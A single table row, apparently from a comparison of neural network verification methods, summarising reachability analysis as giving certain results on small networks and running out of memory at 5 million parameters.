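| Reachability analysis | every label it can decide | all in a chosen set | none | certain | small networks | out of memory at 5 million parameters † |
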